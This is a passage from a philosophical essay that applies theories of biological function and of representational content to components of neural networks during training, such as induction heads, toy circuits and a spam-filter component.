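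The second reply is stronger. Two histories of selection can both be real, whereas conflicting beliefs can't both be true, so there is usually some reason to give up one belief rather than the other. The modern-history theory can settle some conflicts between functions because it counts only recent selection. After enough fine-tuning, the original training is no longer recent, and only the function of preventing insults remains. But engineers often mix some of the original training text into the fine-tuning examples to preserve what the model learned earlier. If the component continues to predict insults in that text and prevent them in the model's own replies, both functions are equally recent. To say that the component has malfunctioned, an engineer must then specify which of the two functions it was supposed to perform.

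## Can a component already have the function it will serve later?

A previous-token head may form thousands of steps before any induction head uses its output. If a component's function depends on what training has already kept it for, supporting induction can't yet be this head's function. That may seem too strict, since a half-built pier already has the function of holding up a bridge that doesn't exist yet. Several theories don't base an item's function on its own past selection, and some of them might allow the head to have its later function in advance.

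### A propensity to survive

In *Functions*, John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) proposed that something has a biological function when it gives the creature that has it a "survival-enhancing propensity". A propensity is a tendency that may never show itself, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A bee's sting has a function even though most bees never use theirs.

Bigelow and Pargetter model their theory on the biologist's notion of fitness. Fitness explains survival because it is a tendency to survive, which an animal has beforehand. If "the fittest" just meant the animals that survived, saying that the fittest survived would explain nothing. Bigelow and Pargetter think selected-effects theories make the same mistake about function. If a trait has a function only because it has already helped its bearers survive, its function can't explain why it survived. On their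 theory, a useful new trait has a function from the start and may last because of it.

Mitchell objects in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* that this doesn't address the explanatory problem that historical theories were meant to solve. The two sides seem to want different explanations, since a propensity helps explain why a trait persists from now on, while past selection helps explain why it is already there.

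Networks don't survive the way animals do, but Bigelow and Pargetter also suggest a more general version, in which an item has a function if its effects give it a propensity for selection. A component would have this propensity if training tended to keep it because of what it does.

The toy model of an induction circuit shows when a half-formed part tends to last because of its contribution. In that model, gradient descent raises the number a by η(1 − abc)bc at each step. Suppose weight decay also lowers a by 0.05ηa. If a, b and c are all 0.1, gradient descent adds about 0.01η to a and weight decay subtracts 0.005η, so a grows, and so do b and c. If all three are 0.04, gradient descent adds about 0.0016η and weight decay subtracts 0.002η, so the whole circuit shrinks towards zero. Removing a part would barely change the loss in either case, but at 0.1 each part already has this tendency,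 even if its value came from the random starting weights.

Under this theory, too many effects may count as functions, because we can imagine a situation in which almost any effect of a trait would help. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) endorse this objection in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* and credit it to Peter McLaughlin. The objection is especially strong for a head near its random starting weights, because such a head could come to do many different jobs, depending on the data.

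Bigelow and Pargetter restrict the relevant situations to the creature's "natural habitat". An organ's habitat is the rest of the body, working as it usually does in that species. A sound organ therefore keeps its function when other organs fail, because it would help if they were healthy. Similarly, a previous-token head would help a great deal if a working induction head were present, so it already has its later function if its habitat includes one. Only its present contribution counts if the habitat is the checkpoint as it stands. Bigelow and Pargetter define the habitat by what is usual for the species, but a network trained only once has no species to determine which habitat applies.

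The sound of the heartbeat is a harder case for Bigelow and Pargetter. Doctors use it to detect disease, so it helps people survive, but it seems wrong to say that its function is to alert doctors. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped. They suggest that a careful version of the theory might exclude such automatic contributions, but they don't supply one.

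### Contributing to a goal

Christopher Boorse defines a function as a contribution to a goal. He takes his sense of "goal" from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Roughly, a system has a goal if it tends to reach or return to a certain state from many starting points. For organisms, the relevant goals are survival and reproduction. According to Garson's *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Boorse takes a trait's physiological function to be its typical contribution, among members of the species of the same age and sex, to an organism's chances of achieving these goals.

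The reference to age suits half-formed parts well. A five-year-old's ovaries don't release eggs, but nothing is wrong with them, because that is typical at five. They also contribute to her *prospects* of reproducing, because without them she would be less likely to have children later. Similarly, removing a previous-token head at step 5,000 might hardly change the loss at that step but make a low loss at step 50,000 less likely. If the network's goal is a low loss, the head could already have the function of contributing to that goal.

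But the goal may not belong to the network. While training continues, the network and gradient descent together tend towards a low loss. If someone disturbs a useful weight, later updates will usually compensate, which does not happen in a frozen checkpoint. On Boorse's theory, the head's function may therefore depend on its being part of a larger system that includes the training procedure.

Mossio and colleagues cite Mark Bedau's objection that the cybernetic definition also covers physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl from many starting points, but it has no goal in any interesting sense. This objection makes the definition awkward to apply to training, since people often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill. Mossio and colleagues also object that Boorse can't separate functions from accidental contributions to a goal.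 Boorse replies that the boundary is inevitably vague and depends on how consistently the part makes its contribution.

### Parts that maintain one another

Mossio and colleagues try to use what a part does now to explain why it exists. They begin with systems that keep themselves going, such as a candle flame, which keeps burning by vaporising wax and drawing in oxygen. The flame's components have no functions, however, because they all combine to produce one pattern and make no distinct contributions.

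On their organizational account, a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
- The system is differentiated, which means that it produces distinct parts that help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function, because the body doesn't produce it. A heart that can't pump is dysfunctional because the body still maintains it, though it no longer helps maintain the body.

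During training, the toy circuit comes close to meeting these conditions. The correction to each part depends on the product of the other two, so if someone held a at zero, the corrections to b and c would stop and weight decay would shrink them both toward zero. The half-formed parts can already sustain one another at 0.1 each, but not at 0.04.

The circuit depends on an outside procedure to calculate and apply every correction. Mossio and colleagues allow for some outside support, since they count the rotating cells that form in a liquid heated from below as self-maintaining, although the cells depend on the heat. But the moving liquid keeps those cells in order, whereas the circuit only affects the calculation by which something else repairs it. A defender of the account could reasonably refuse to call this self-maintenance. The repairs also end with training. Frozen weights stay the same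 whether or not they are useful, so after training no component helps to maintain anything.

*Against Organizational Functions* (Garson 2017) argues that the account assigns functions too liberally. Its main example is panic disorder. Someone who has had a panic attack becomes more alert to unusual bodily sensations and so misreads more of them as signs of disaster. The person also avoids whatever seemed to cause the attack, so never learns that it is harmless. The alertness, the false beliefs and the attacks sustain one another in different ways, so the account implies that they have functions, though doctors regard the condition as a dysfunction. A network that learns by acting could get into a similar loop if one bad result made it avoid an option and so miss the experience that would correct it.

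One reply is to count only contributions to the whole organism. Garson thinks this gives up the account's generality, since its defenders also want to attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. But he doesn't claim that parts of panic disorder could never have functions, since he thinks the parts of a tumour can have functions for the tumour. He argues that something doesn't have a function just because it helps itself persist.

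Reproductive organs raise the opposite problem, because they seem to have functions even though they don't keep the individual alive. Mossio and colleagues answer that individuals belong to larger systems that last over generations. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) develops this idea further.

### What a part can do now

On Cummins's theory, a half-formed circuit has a function if it can already do something that helps explain a capacity of the system. The addition circuit at epoch 8,000 helps explain how the network answers its training sums, so it has a function relative to that capacity.

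A checkpoint also has a capacity to learn. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments suggest that a working previous-token head helps explain how quickly the network can acquire induction. Relative to that capacity, the head's function is to help other parts form, even while it contributes almost nothing to the network's predictions.

This is still not the same as having its later function in advance, because Cummins ties functions to present abilities. If an induction head will encode tasks at step 100,000 but can't at step 5,000, encoding tasks is not its function at step 5,000. It may be able to become an encoder of tasks, but that is different from being able to encode them.

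Critics complain that this approach gives no principled way to choose which capacities matter. Carl Craver, who defends it, replies that the choice depends on background assumptions outside the theory. Valerie Hardcastle says it depends on the goals of the science concerned. Stroking an infant's palm makes the chin twitch, and medical researchers use this reflex to judge how far the brain has developed. Hardcastle says the reflex therefore has the function of indicating brain development, although it is an accident of the brain's wiring. By that standard, an induction head that researchers use to judge how far training has progressed would have the function of indicating progress, which is very different from what most people mean when they ask what the head is for.

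### Do these theories avoid history?

Garson argues that Boorse's theory, the propensity theory and causal-role analysis need history after all to separate functions from accidents and allow for malfunction. If ultraviolet radiation poisoned most frogs, for example, the damage would become typical of frogs, and it would count as healthy under a theory based on what is typical now. Boorse avoids this by including the past, further back than "a lifetime or two", in what is typical. Causal-role theorists often say that a part malfunctions if it can't do what other parts of its type do, so Garson thinks they need to include the past too.

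They could instead call a part dysfunctional when it can't do what people want. But Garson would prefer not to need sleep, and that doesn't make sleep a dysfunction. The preference would at least have to be a reasonable expectation, and what we can reasonably expect of a hand depends on what hands have usually done.

The propensity theory depends on history through its notion of a natural habitat. Bigelow and Pargetter accept that if the Arctic ice melted suddenly, a polar bear's natural habitat would still be the ice for a while. Garson concludes that a natural habitat is something like the environment in which a species recently thrived. If so, an accidental double of the addition network would have no functions even on the propensity theory, because it would have no past and therefore no natural habitat. Garson concedes that the theory can attribute functions to new traits, such as a mutation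 that protects a flour beetle from a pesticide, because flour beetles as a species already have a natural habitat.

Defenders of Boorse and Cummins can reasonably reply that, in their theories, history may be needed to say what is normal but isn't part of what a function is. Boorse holds that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and he uses what is typical only to define disease. If so, a component can have a function without a history, though we may need to compare it with other networks to call it faulty or unfinished. The reply doesn't help the propensity theory, because that theory includes the habitat in its definition of function.

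Garson accepts that one theory, Bence Nanay's modal theory, really is ahistorical. It bases a trait's function on what the trait does in nearby possible situations. Neander and Rosenberg object that it would count lactose intolerance in most Pacific Islanders as a dysfunction, which biologists don't. Nanay answers that which situations count as nearby depends on what we want to explain, but Garson doesn't think this helps. Training makes the problem worse, because nearly every half-formed component is only a few small corrections away from a better version, and so could count as dysfunctional for most of training.

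### What the makers intended

Intentions provide the clearest cases of a thing having a function before it performs it. A nutcracker is for cracking nuts before it has cracked any, because its maker intended it to crack them. Some philosophers, such as Andrew Woodfield, treat intended function as the basic kind and regard talk of functions in nature as a metaphor.

Bigelow and Pargetter object that even tools have features with unplanned functions. Someone may make an exact copy of a hammer because hammers of that shape work well, without realising that the shape gives the hammer its balance. They also object that explaining functions by plans risks circularity, since plans are representations and representation may itself depend on functions. A defender of the explanation can reply that the planner's mind gets its functions from elsewhere, perhaps from evolution. Plans would then explain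 the functions of tools but not functions in general.

AI developers are in much the same position as the toolmaker. They choose the loss and the data to get a network that does certain tasks well, so the network as a whole has an intended function at every checkpoint, even before training starts. They may hope that the network will develop whatever parts it needs, but that doesn't give any particular circuit an intended function. There are exceptions. Chen and colleagues deliberately encouraged one structure by rewarding attention between grammatically connected words, so that structure had an intended function while it was still forming.

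Bigelow and Pargetter think an artefact's function depends on what people have in mind when they select it, so the intention can also come after the artefact already exists. If an engineer finds a half-formed induction circuit and keeps the checkpoint for what that circuit will become, the circuit could gain its later function at that moment. No circuit gains such a function if the engineer keeps the checkpoint only because its loss is low.

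### Embryos and ancestors

An embryo's limb bud can't walk or grasp, but its function is to become a limb. This is because such buds grew into limbs in earlier generations, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes that produce the buds. The fins of the fish from which land animals descend also gave rise to limbs, over millions of years. But those fins were not for walking at the time, because the fish had no ancestors whose fins had become legs.

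A checkpoint from the first run of a new training recipe (the code, data and settings for a run) resembles the fish. No earlier network has passed through the same stage, so the checkpoint's half-formed parts can't get a function from what such parts became in earlier networks.

Reusing a training recipe makes it easier to predict how a network's components will develop. But a regular sequence, such as the one Chen and colleagues found from syntactic attention to grammar, doesn't give the earlier stage the purpose of producing the later one, just as cliffs don't exist to make beaches even though they regularly erode into them.

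Selection among training recipes could give a component its later function before it can serve it. Suppose a company tries several recipes and keeps one because its networks form previous-token heads early and learn induction soon afterwards. The recipe then has the role that genes have in an embryo. In the next network trained with it, a previous-token head at step 5,000 is there partly because such heads led to induction in earlier networks. It is reasonable to say that this head already has the function of supporting induction, even if no induction head exists yet. This function would be more specific than the derived one that gradient descent might give every component.

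Real recipes probably rarely have such a neat history. If every rival recipe also produces induction heads, induction doesn't explain why the company kept this one. Engineers also tend to change the network's size and the data between models, and they may train a very large network only once.

Matching the parts of one network with those of another is also hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lineage of traits as connected by the mechanisms of inheritance, and an embryo's limb bud appears where its parents' limb buds did. But with new starting weights, the fifth head in a layer may do induction in one run and something else in the next. Ancestry could therefore give a function to a head that is already recognisable as a previous-token head, but not to one that doesn't yet differ from its neighbours. Repeating a run with the same starting weights and the same examples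 in the same order would make the heads easy to match, but the runs would then have no differences for selection to act on.

### Two identical checkpoints

An original thought experiment separates these theories more clearly. Two computers train networks A and B using the same recipe, the same starting weights, and the same examples in the same order. At step 50,000, the networks have identical weights and histories. Each contains a previous-token head but no induction head. An engineer tosses a coin to decide what to do with them. As a result, she will release A as it is and train B for another 50,000 steps, during which an induction circuit will form.

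On selected-effects theories, the two heads must have the same functions, because, as Garson puts it, a trait's function "depends entirely on its history, not on its current dispositions". They also have the same functions under causal-role analysis, because their present abilities are the same and A could learn induction just as easily if someone trained it.

On the propensity theory, the two heads can come to have different functions. Training has been the natural habitat of both networks, so at first both heads have the function of helping other parts to form. After A has been in use for long enough, use becomes its natural habitat. No new parts form during use, so A's head loses that function while B's head keeps it, although nothing in A has changed. Bigelow and Pargetter accept that there is no precise moment when a habitat changes.

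Boorse's theory also allows a difference between A and B, because it depends on a comparison group. A's half-formed circuit looks defective compared with other released models, most of which can do induction, while the same circuit in B looks normal compared with other networks halfway through a long run. On the organizational account, any difference begins when training resumes, because only B's parts can then sustain one another. The engineer's intentions for A and B differ as soon as the coin lands, but they concern the whole networks, not the heads.

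None of these theories gives B's head a function merely because it *will* support induction. Suppose a fire destroys B the next day. If the head's function depended on the actual future, the head would never have had that function, even before the fire. A propensity doesn't depend on what actually happens, so the sting of a bee that never stings anything still has a function.

The coin toss made A a finished network and B a partially trained one without changing a weight in either. "Partially trained" therefore describes a network's relation to some plan or standard for its training. Similarly, a runner who has covered ten kilometres has finished a 10 km race but is only halfway through a 20 km one. Neither network contains a complete induction circuit, and both would improve with more training. These facts concern the networks themselves, but they are as true of A as of B, and many released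 networks would also improve with more training.

An embryo, by contrast, is immature even if it will die tomorrow, because the normal development of its kind sets the standard. A network could have a similar standard if its training recipe had a fixed length and people had kept using it because networks trained for that length did well. By that standard, A would be unfinished even after its release. But engineers can change the length whenever they like, and after enough successful releases at step 50,000, a network exactly like A would count as fully trained.

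## Is having a function a matter of degree, or only vague at the edges?

On a selected-effects theory, a component gets its function from its past, when training has kept it because of some effect it has. The theory doesn't specify how much of this selection is enough. Suppose that by step 3,000 an attention head does some induction, and training has just begun to keep it for that. A researcher might hesitate to call induction the head's function for any of four reasons.

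Perhaps training has favoured the head only weakly so far. Perhaps the word "function" has borderline cases and this head is one of them, as a man of 1.8 metres is for the word "tall". Perhaps several functions fit the head's history equally well. If nearly all the repeated words in the training text were names, for example, the head could be for finding repeated words or for finding repeated names. Or perhaps it has one definite function and the researcher doesn't know which, because nobody saved the earlier checkpoints.

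All four cause the same hesitation but have different remedies. More training can strengthen weak selection, and better records can remove ignorance, but neither helps if two functions fit the whole record equally well. Vagueness is even harder to resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to some method from cases that are absolutely borderline. A boy may look like a borderline case of obesity until his mother calculates his body mass index. A case is absolutely borderline if no possible inquiry could settle it. Someone who thinks the head at step 3,000 is absolutely borderline expects the question to stay open even if we know every update.

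### Selection comes in degrees

In 2020 the philosopher John Matthewson argued that selected-effects theorists had overlooked a problem. They say that natural selection creates functions, and natural selection comes in degrees, but like everyone else they treat functions as all or nothing. Nobody says that storing bile is the gall bladder's function to a certain extent. Selected-effects theorists must therefore either explain how a graded process yields an all-or-nothing result or accept that functions come in degrees too.

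Matthewson describes three ways in which selection is graded, the simplest of which is strength. Nostril hairs keep particles out of the airways, so losing them might mean a few more infections. Losing the channels that carry chloride through cell membranes causes cystic fibrosis, which is far worse. Selection has favoured both traits, but the channels more strongly. The strength of selection can also differ between two effects of one part. The shape of the white of the eye matters for vision, and its pale colour helps other people see where someone is looking. An ancestor with blurred vision was probably at a greater disadvantage than one whose gaze was hard to follow.

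Selection can also be more or less recent. In the standard story of the peppered moth, which simplifies the real history, selection favoured dark wings only while soot blackened the tree trunks, and pale wings before and after.

The last kind of gradation is in how much the members of a population affect one another. Selection is intense when many animals fight over scarce food, and marginal when a few scattered animals hardly affect one another. Matthewson doubts that one scale could combine all three kinds. A population is as connected as it can be when every member affects every other, but the strength of selection has no obvious maximum.

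In a network, even the strength with which training favours a weight depends on how we measure it. In the two-weight network, the first weight accounted for 80% of the first improvement, four times as much as the second. Once weight decay has brought both weights to a steady level, the first needs a correction of 0.037 at each step to stay there, twice the second's 0.0185. But relative to the size of each weight, the corrections are equal, since each replaces 5% of its weight.

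### Is there a threshold?

The obvious way to keep functions all-or-nothing is to count an effect as a function once selection for it is strong enough. Matthewson objects that nothing in biology seems to fix how strong that is. If biologists chose the threshold for convenience, functions would depend on human interests, which selected-effects theorists want to avoid. If any amount of selection were enough, there would be far too many functions. If only the strongest or most recent selection counted, there would be too few. For example, helping others to follow one's gaze would not be a function of the eye at all. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help without a biological rule for how it varies.

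He insists that this is not a complaint about vagueness. Even a blurred threshold would need a reason for lying in one region of the scale rather than another. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but we know roughly where the borderline cases are because we know how people use the word. If functions are to be natural facts, their boundary can't depend on how people use a word.

Matthewson also thinks a threshold would misdescribe the moths. If functions are all-or-nothing, then soon after the trees become pale again, either both wing colours are for camouflage in just the same way, neither is, or only one is. It seems more accurate to him to say that both have the function, but that the function of the dark wings is waning.

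He therefore leans towards graded functions, where an effect is a function to the degree that selection favoured the trait for producing it. But then it would almost never be true to say that an effect is *not* a function. A quiet heart may occasionally have harmed one of our ancestors because nobody noticed that it was diseased, so thumping would be a function of the heart to some tiny degree. There would be just as many tiny malfunctions. Some philosophers of medicine require every disease to involve a malfunction, partly so that doctors can't classify behaviour as a disease merely because society disapproves of it. That requirement would exclude very little if almost everyone had some slight malfunction.

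Having a function to a high degree is different from performing it well. On the graded view, an attention head may have the function of finding the right earlier word to a high degree and still often miss it. Another head may find the word every time even though this is barely its function, because training has only just begun to preserve the head for doing so. An engineer could apply this distinction by treating the first head's failures as more serious malfunctions than any failures of the second.

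Partial content is harder to understand. Suppose a head's activity represents an earlier word because of the head's function. If the head has that function only to a small degree, it isn't clear what it would mean to represent the word to a small degree. Shea suggests that the content in some marginal cases is genuine but may explain less. That seems better than saying that the head's activity is only partly about the word.

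Rejecting the selected-effects account of function may not avoid the problem. Matthewson points out that a part's contribution to survival also comes in degrees, and so does how typical it is of its kind. A component's causal role comes in degrees too, since switching the component off may raise the loss by a lot or by almost nothing.

### Kingsbury's reply

In 2023 Kingsbury defended the view, which Matthewson had quickly dismissed, that any amount of selection is enough for a full function. Selected-effects theorists already allow one trait to have several functions, without assuming that all of them matter equally to survival. She holds that our interests determine which functions we notice but not which ones exist. Similarly, causal explanations always leave out minor causes, but those causes are still real.

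Kingsbury argues that this wouldn't turn every useful effect into a function. In the minimal case, an effect is a function if it led one ancestor with the trait to outreproduce competitors without it, and that ancestor passed the trait on. Noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't their function, because it never led people with noses to have more children than people without them. A Bible in a soldier's breast pocket may stop a bullet, but that isn't its function unless his family makes a tradition of carrying one. She admits that such examples don't show that her rule draws the line between functions and accidents in the right place.

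She also argues that the moths' dark and pale wings are both for camouflage to the same extent, even though dark wings can't perform that function on pale trees. Dark wings keep their full function there, just as a can opener does when there are no cans. This leaves much less reason to think that functions come in degrees when the environment changes.

Her rule is less convincing for a network. Each training step usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and the resulting update changes almost every weight. Suppose a network's output is a single weight that starts at 0.1, and the step size is 0.1. The first batch has a target of 1, so the weight's effect is helpful and the update increases it to 0.19. The second batch has a target of −1, so the same effect is harmful and the update reduces the weight to 0.071, below its starting value. Without the first batch, though,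 the weight would be −0.01, so its helpful effect on that batch is part of the reason it has its present value. If any amount of selection is enough, the weight has the function of raising the output, even though the two updates together reduced the weight.

In a large network, something similar happens to an enormous number of weights at every step. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that many of these small reinforcements are noise. The point about noses doesn't help either, because it depends on there having been no noseless people to compete. A weight could always have been slightly larger or smaller, and gradient descent calculates the effect of that difference at every step.

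Kingsbury could reply that luck isn't selection. Then only the average push that the training data give a weight would matter, not the noise of individual batches. Suppose the average push is 0.001 per step in one direction, while the noise is typically 0.1 per step in either direction. After n steps the push adds up to 0.001n, but the noise partly cancels out, typically leaving about 0.1√n. The two are equal after 10,000 steps. Before then, the weight's value is mostly due to luck, even though the push is present from the first step.

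One could say that a component gains a function when selection accounts for more of its present state than luck does. This gives at least some reason to put the boundary in one region rather than another, and that reason depends on facts about training, not on anyone's interests. But selection's share grows smoothly, so we would still need to explain why the boundary should be at half. Kingsbury's own rule avoids that question, but under it the difference between a function and a lucky accident almost disappears in a network.

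### One training step at a time

Vagueness leads to a well-known paradox, the sorites, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to turn it into something else, but removing enough of them does. A long training run allows the same argument:

- At step 0, a head with random weights does not have the function of induction.
- If a head doesn't have that function at one step, a single further update can't give it the function.
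- Therefore, the head doesn't have the function at step 100,000.

By then the head may have done induction reliably for tens of thousands of steps, with training repairing it after every disturbance, so the conclusion is false on a selected-effects theory. The starting point looks safe, which leaves the claim that no single update gives the head its function. In standard logic, denying that claim means that some particular update does. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, lists three of the most popular responses: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth.

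Epistemicists accept that there is such an update but say we can't know which one it is. Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that this is because knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the head gains its function at step 3,412. A researcher who looks at it then and judges that it has the function would almost certainly have judged the same at step 3,411, and would have been wrong. The judgement at step 3,412 is therefore correct partly by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Saving more checkpoints wouldn't help, because those just before and after the change would look the same to us.

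Many philosophers find it incredible that a loosely used word could pick out step 3,412 as the exact point at which the head gained its function. Epistemicists reply that words get much of their meaning by default rather than by anyone's decision. Critics also point out that any attitude towards such a threshold would be odd. It would be comical to fear that one had become old between one birthday and the next, or to hope that the head had gained its function at step 3,412 rather than 3,413.

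Supervaluationists hold that a vague word leaves several sharp meanings open. "Function" might require training to have preserved an attention head because of its effect for at least 100 steps, or 1,000, or 5,000. A statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. At step 3,000, it may be neither true nor false that the head is for induction. But it is true that the head either has that function or doesn't, because this holds wherever we draw the line. It is also true that a single update gives the head its function, although this isn't true of any particular update. Critics find this evasive and note that supervaluationists have to add that they don't really believe in a sharp threshold.

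Degree theorists assign statements a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose the truth value of "this head is for induction" rises evenly from 0 at step 0 to 1 at step 10,000. Each claim that one more update makes no difference is then only 0.0001 short of complete truth, but 10,000 such errors lead from a truth to a falsehood. The small size of each error explains why the step-by-step argument is so tempting. Critics complain that degree theory replaces one suspiciously sharp line with infinitely many, such as the one between a truth value of 0.3234 and everything above it.

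*Vagueness, truth and logic* (Fine, 1975) also raises a technical objection to extending the ordinary truth tables in this way, because borderline statements can be logically connected. Suppose training has kept head A for induction slightly longer and more strongly than head B, and "A has the function" is true to degree 0.5 and "B has the function" to degree 0.49. "B has the function and A doesn't" should be plainly false, since A meets any standard that B meets. But degree theorists usually give a conjunction the value of its less true part. "A doesn't have the function" is 0.5 true, so the conjunction is 0.49 true. Supervaluationists correctly count it as false, because no acceptable way of drawing the line includes B and leaves out A. Fine later gave up supervaluationism for a theory on which vagueness concerns a range of cases rather than a single one. On that theory, the vagueness would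 belong to the series of training steps, not to the checkpoint at step 3,000 alone.

Degrees of truth are easy to confuse with degrees of function. A man of 2.1 metres is taller than a man of 2 metres, but it is completely true that both are tall. Similarly, one head could have a function to a greater degree than another, although it is completely true that both have it. Someone could also believe that functions are all or nothing but that the word "function" is vague about where they start. Matthewson's question remains on any of the three theories. Supervaluationists, for instance, need a range of acceptable places to draw the line, and he would ask what in nature makes 100 steps acceptable but not one step or 50,000.

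### Do sudden changes supply the boundary?

Matthewson knew of no clear transition in biology at which selection starts to produce functions. Neural network training may have such a transition, since induction circuits and some other structures form abruptly. If a circuit's performance hardly changes for thousands of steps and then jumps, its function may begin at the jump.

The toy model with three numbers only partly supports this. Under weight decay, three equal numbers settle at about 0.98 if they start above a threshold very close to 0.05, and shrink toward zero if they start below it. This is the kind of boundary Matthewson was looking for. It depends on the loss and the strength of the decay, not on anyone's interests, and it separates circuits that training keeps from those it lets disappear.

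But the tipping point comes long before the jump. With a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the numbers take about 1,000 steps to reach 0.3, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. In roughly 330 more steps they reach 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.04. By the time the loss fell sharply, training had been keeping the circuit for a thousand steps because of what its parts did together, though someone who watched the loss would say that the circuit appeared in the last few hundred steps. The addition circuit also began to form long before its network suddenly improved.

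The jump is therefore a sudden change in performance, and the function may have appeared earlier. The jump isn't a sharp boundary even for performance, because a sorites argument works just as well on 330 steps as on 100,000. But abruptness does narrow the range of borderline cases, and if the doubtful period takes up 0.3% of a run, an engineer will seldom have to worry about it.

The tipping point is a better candidate for a natural boundary, but it concerns what training *will* do to a circuit. On a selected-effects theory, a circuit that starts just above it by luck gains its function only after training has kept it for a while, and how long is vague. In a real network, noise could also push a circuit back and forth across the tipping point several times. Not every component has a tipping point, either. Ge and colleagues found that some features develop gradually, and for those, training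 provides no more of a natural boundary than biology does.

### What the frog sees

The other source of doubt, that several functions may fit equally well, would remain even if selection were as strong and recent as possible. The standard example is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild these are usually flies, so it gets fed. The brain state that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving, and which of these it represents determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a rolling pellet is making a mistake if the state means "food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

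Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's habit is to snap at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the two always occur together, either habit is equally useful. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for the properties that *cause* its success.

That reply isn't enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because traits often succeed through a chain of causes. A gene might change the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen, which lets it live on higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and survives. Every link in the chain helped, so selection favoured the gene for all of them. Similarly, the frog caught food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and neither the detecting nor the catching is a mere side effect like the heart's thumping.

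Millikan explains the signal's meaning by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system has done its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal means that there is food there. One objection is that success required more than food. An infected fly would have made the frog ill, and a nearby crow might have eaten the frog, so the signal might have to mean something like "healthy food with no crow nearby".

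Millikan's answer looks stranger when applied to an imaginary animal, the kimu. Kimus are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimus enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to watch the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps kimus away from snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore means that there are fewer snorfs this way, not that something is red. Yet a kimu with the mutation would approach a crowd of snorfs carrying a red flag. Millikan accepts the result and says we shouldn't confuse what a state represents with what causes it.

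Neander holds that the signal means whatever the visual system has the function of responding to. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On this view, the signal means something small, dark and moving, and the frog makes no mistake about the pellet. A frog can still be mistaken, as when one with a certain kind of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which isn't small.

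In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga divides the problem in two. Some of the candidates lie at different points along the causal path to the signal, such as the insect and the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Others are properties of the same insect, such as being small, being nutritious and being a fly. He thinks Millikan's theory deals with the first group, since a pattern of light doesn't feed the animal, but not with the second. He proposes choosing, from all the properties that explain the past success of the signal's user, the one that best explains why the others occur together.

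Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide it to its prey. If it ate only mosquitoes, these neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the target is small, winged and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it has wings or is nutritious. But real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and none of these explains the presence of the others. Artiga accepts that the signal then means something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", which he considers close enough to "bug".

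The three theories assign different contents, each for a principled reason. Neander's fits the way scientists explain vision, in which the brain registers visible features first. Artiga's fits the way biologists describe behaviour, as when they say that bees collect water. Millikan's connects content with what makes the signal useful. This suggests that we may sometimes have to choose a theory to suit the explanation we want. Papineau accepts that the content of a simple creature's states may be indeterminate if the creature doesn't have separate beliefs and desires. Many components of a network presumably don't have them either, so their content may be indeterminate too.

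### Why more training may not help

Suppose a network learns to filter spam, and one of its components responds to the phrase "act now". Later layers use the component's signal to reject messages. On Neander's theory the signal means that the phrase is present, while on Millikan's it means that the message is spam. Artiga would probably agree with Millikan, because being spam explains why the phrase, an urgent tone and a suspicious link occur together.

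Another 100,000 training steps on the same messages may make the component respond faster and make it harder to disturb. But the component catches spam by detecting the phrase, so anything that strengthens selection for one also strengthens selection for the other. The component would then have more of a function by every measure of degree, and we would be no closer to knowing whether its signal represents spam or the phrase.

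More training can also leave a component responding to two cues instead of one. Suppose that every spam message contains both the phrase and a certain kind of link, and no honest message contains either. The component adds w₁ for the phrase and w₂ for the link, and the total should be 1. Because the two cues always appear together, each update changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at 0.5 and 0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at 0.1 and 0.5, they end at 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is zero in both cases, so further training on it won't bring the weights closer together. Weight decay would slowly make them equal, but the component would still respond to both the phrase and the link.

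If the engineers add honest messages containing "act now" to the training data, the component will have to change, perhaps by relying more on the link. We would learn something about the later component from that change, but it wouldn't settle what the signal meant at the earlier checkpoint, before any such message had affected training.

A signal with indeterminate content can still be definitely wrong. Following supervaluationism, we can call a response a definite error if it is an error on every reasonable account of what the signal means. Suppose the component responds to 1,000 messages, of which 900 are spam containing the phrase, 80 are honest messages containing it, and 20 are honest messages without it. The 900 responses are correct and the 20 are errors, whether the signal means "spam" or "act now". The other 80 are errors only if it means "spam". The component's error rate is therefore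 2% or 10%, and an engineer who has to report a single figure must first choose what the component is supposed to detect.

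## Can a system have a determinate goal before its training is complete?

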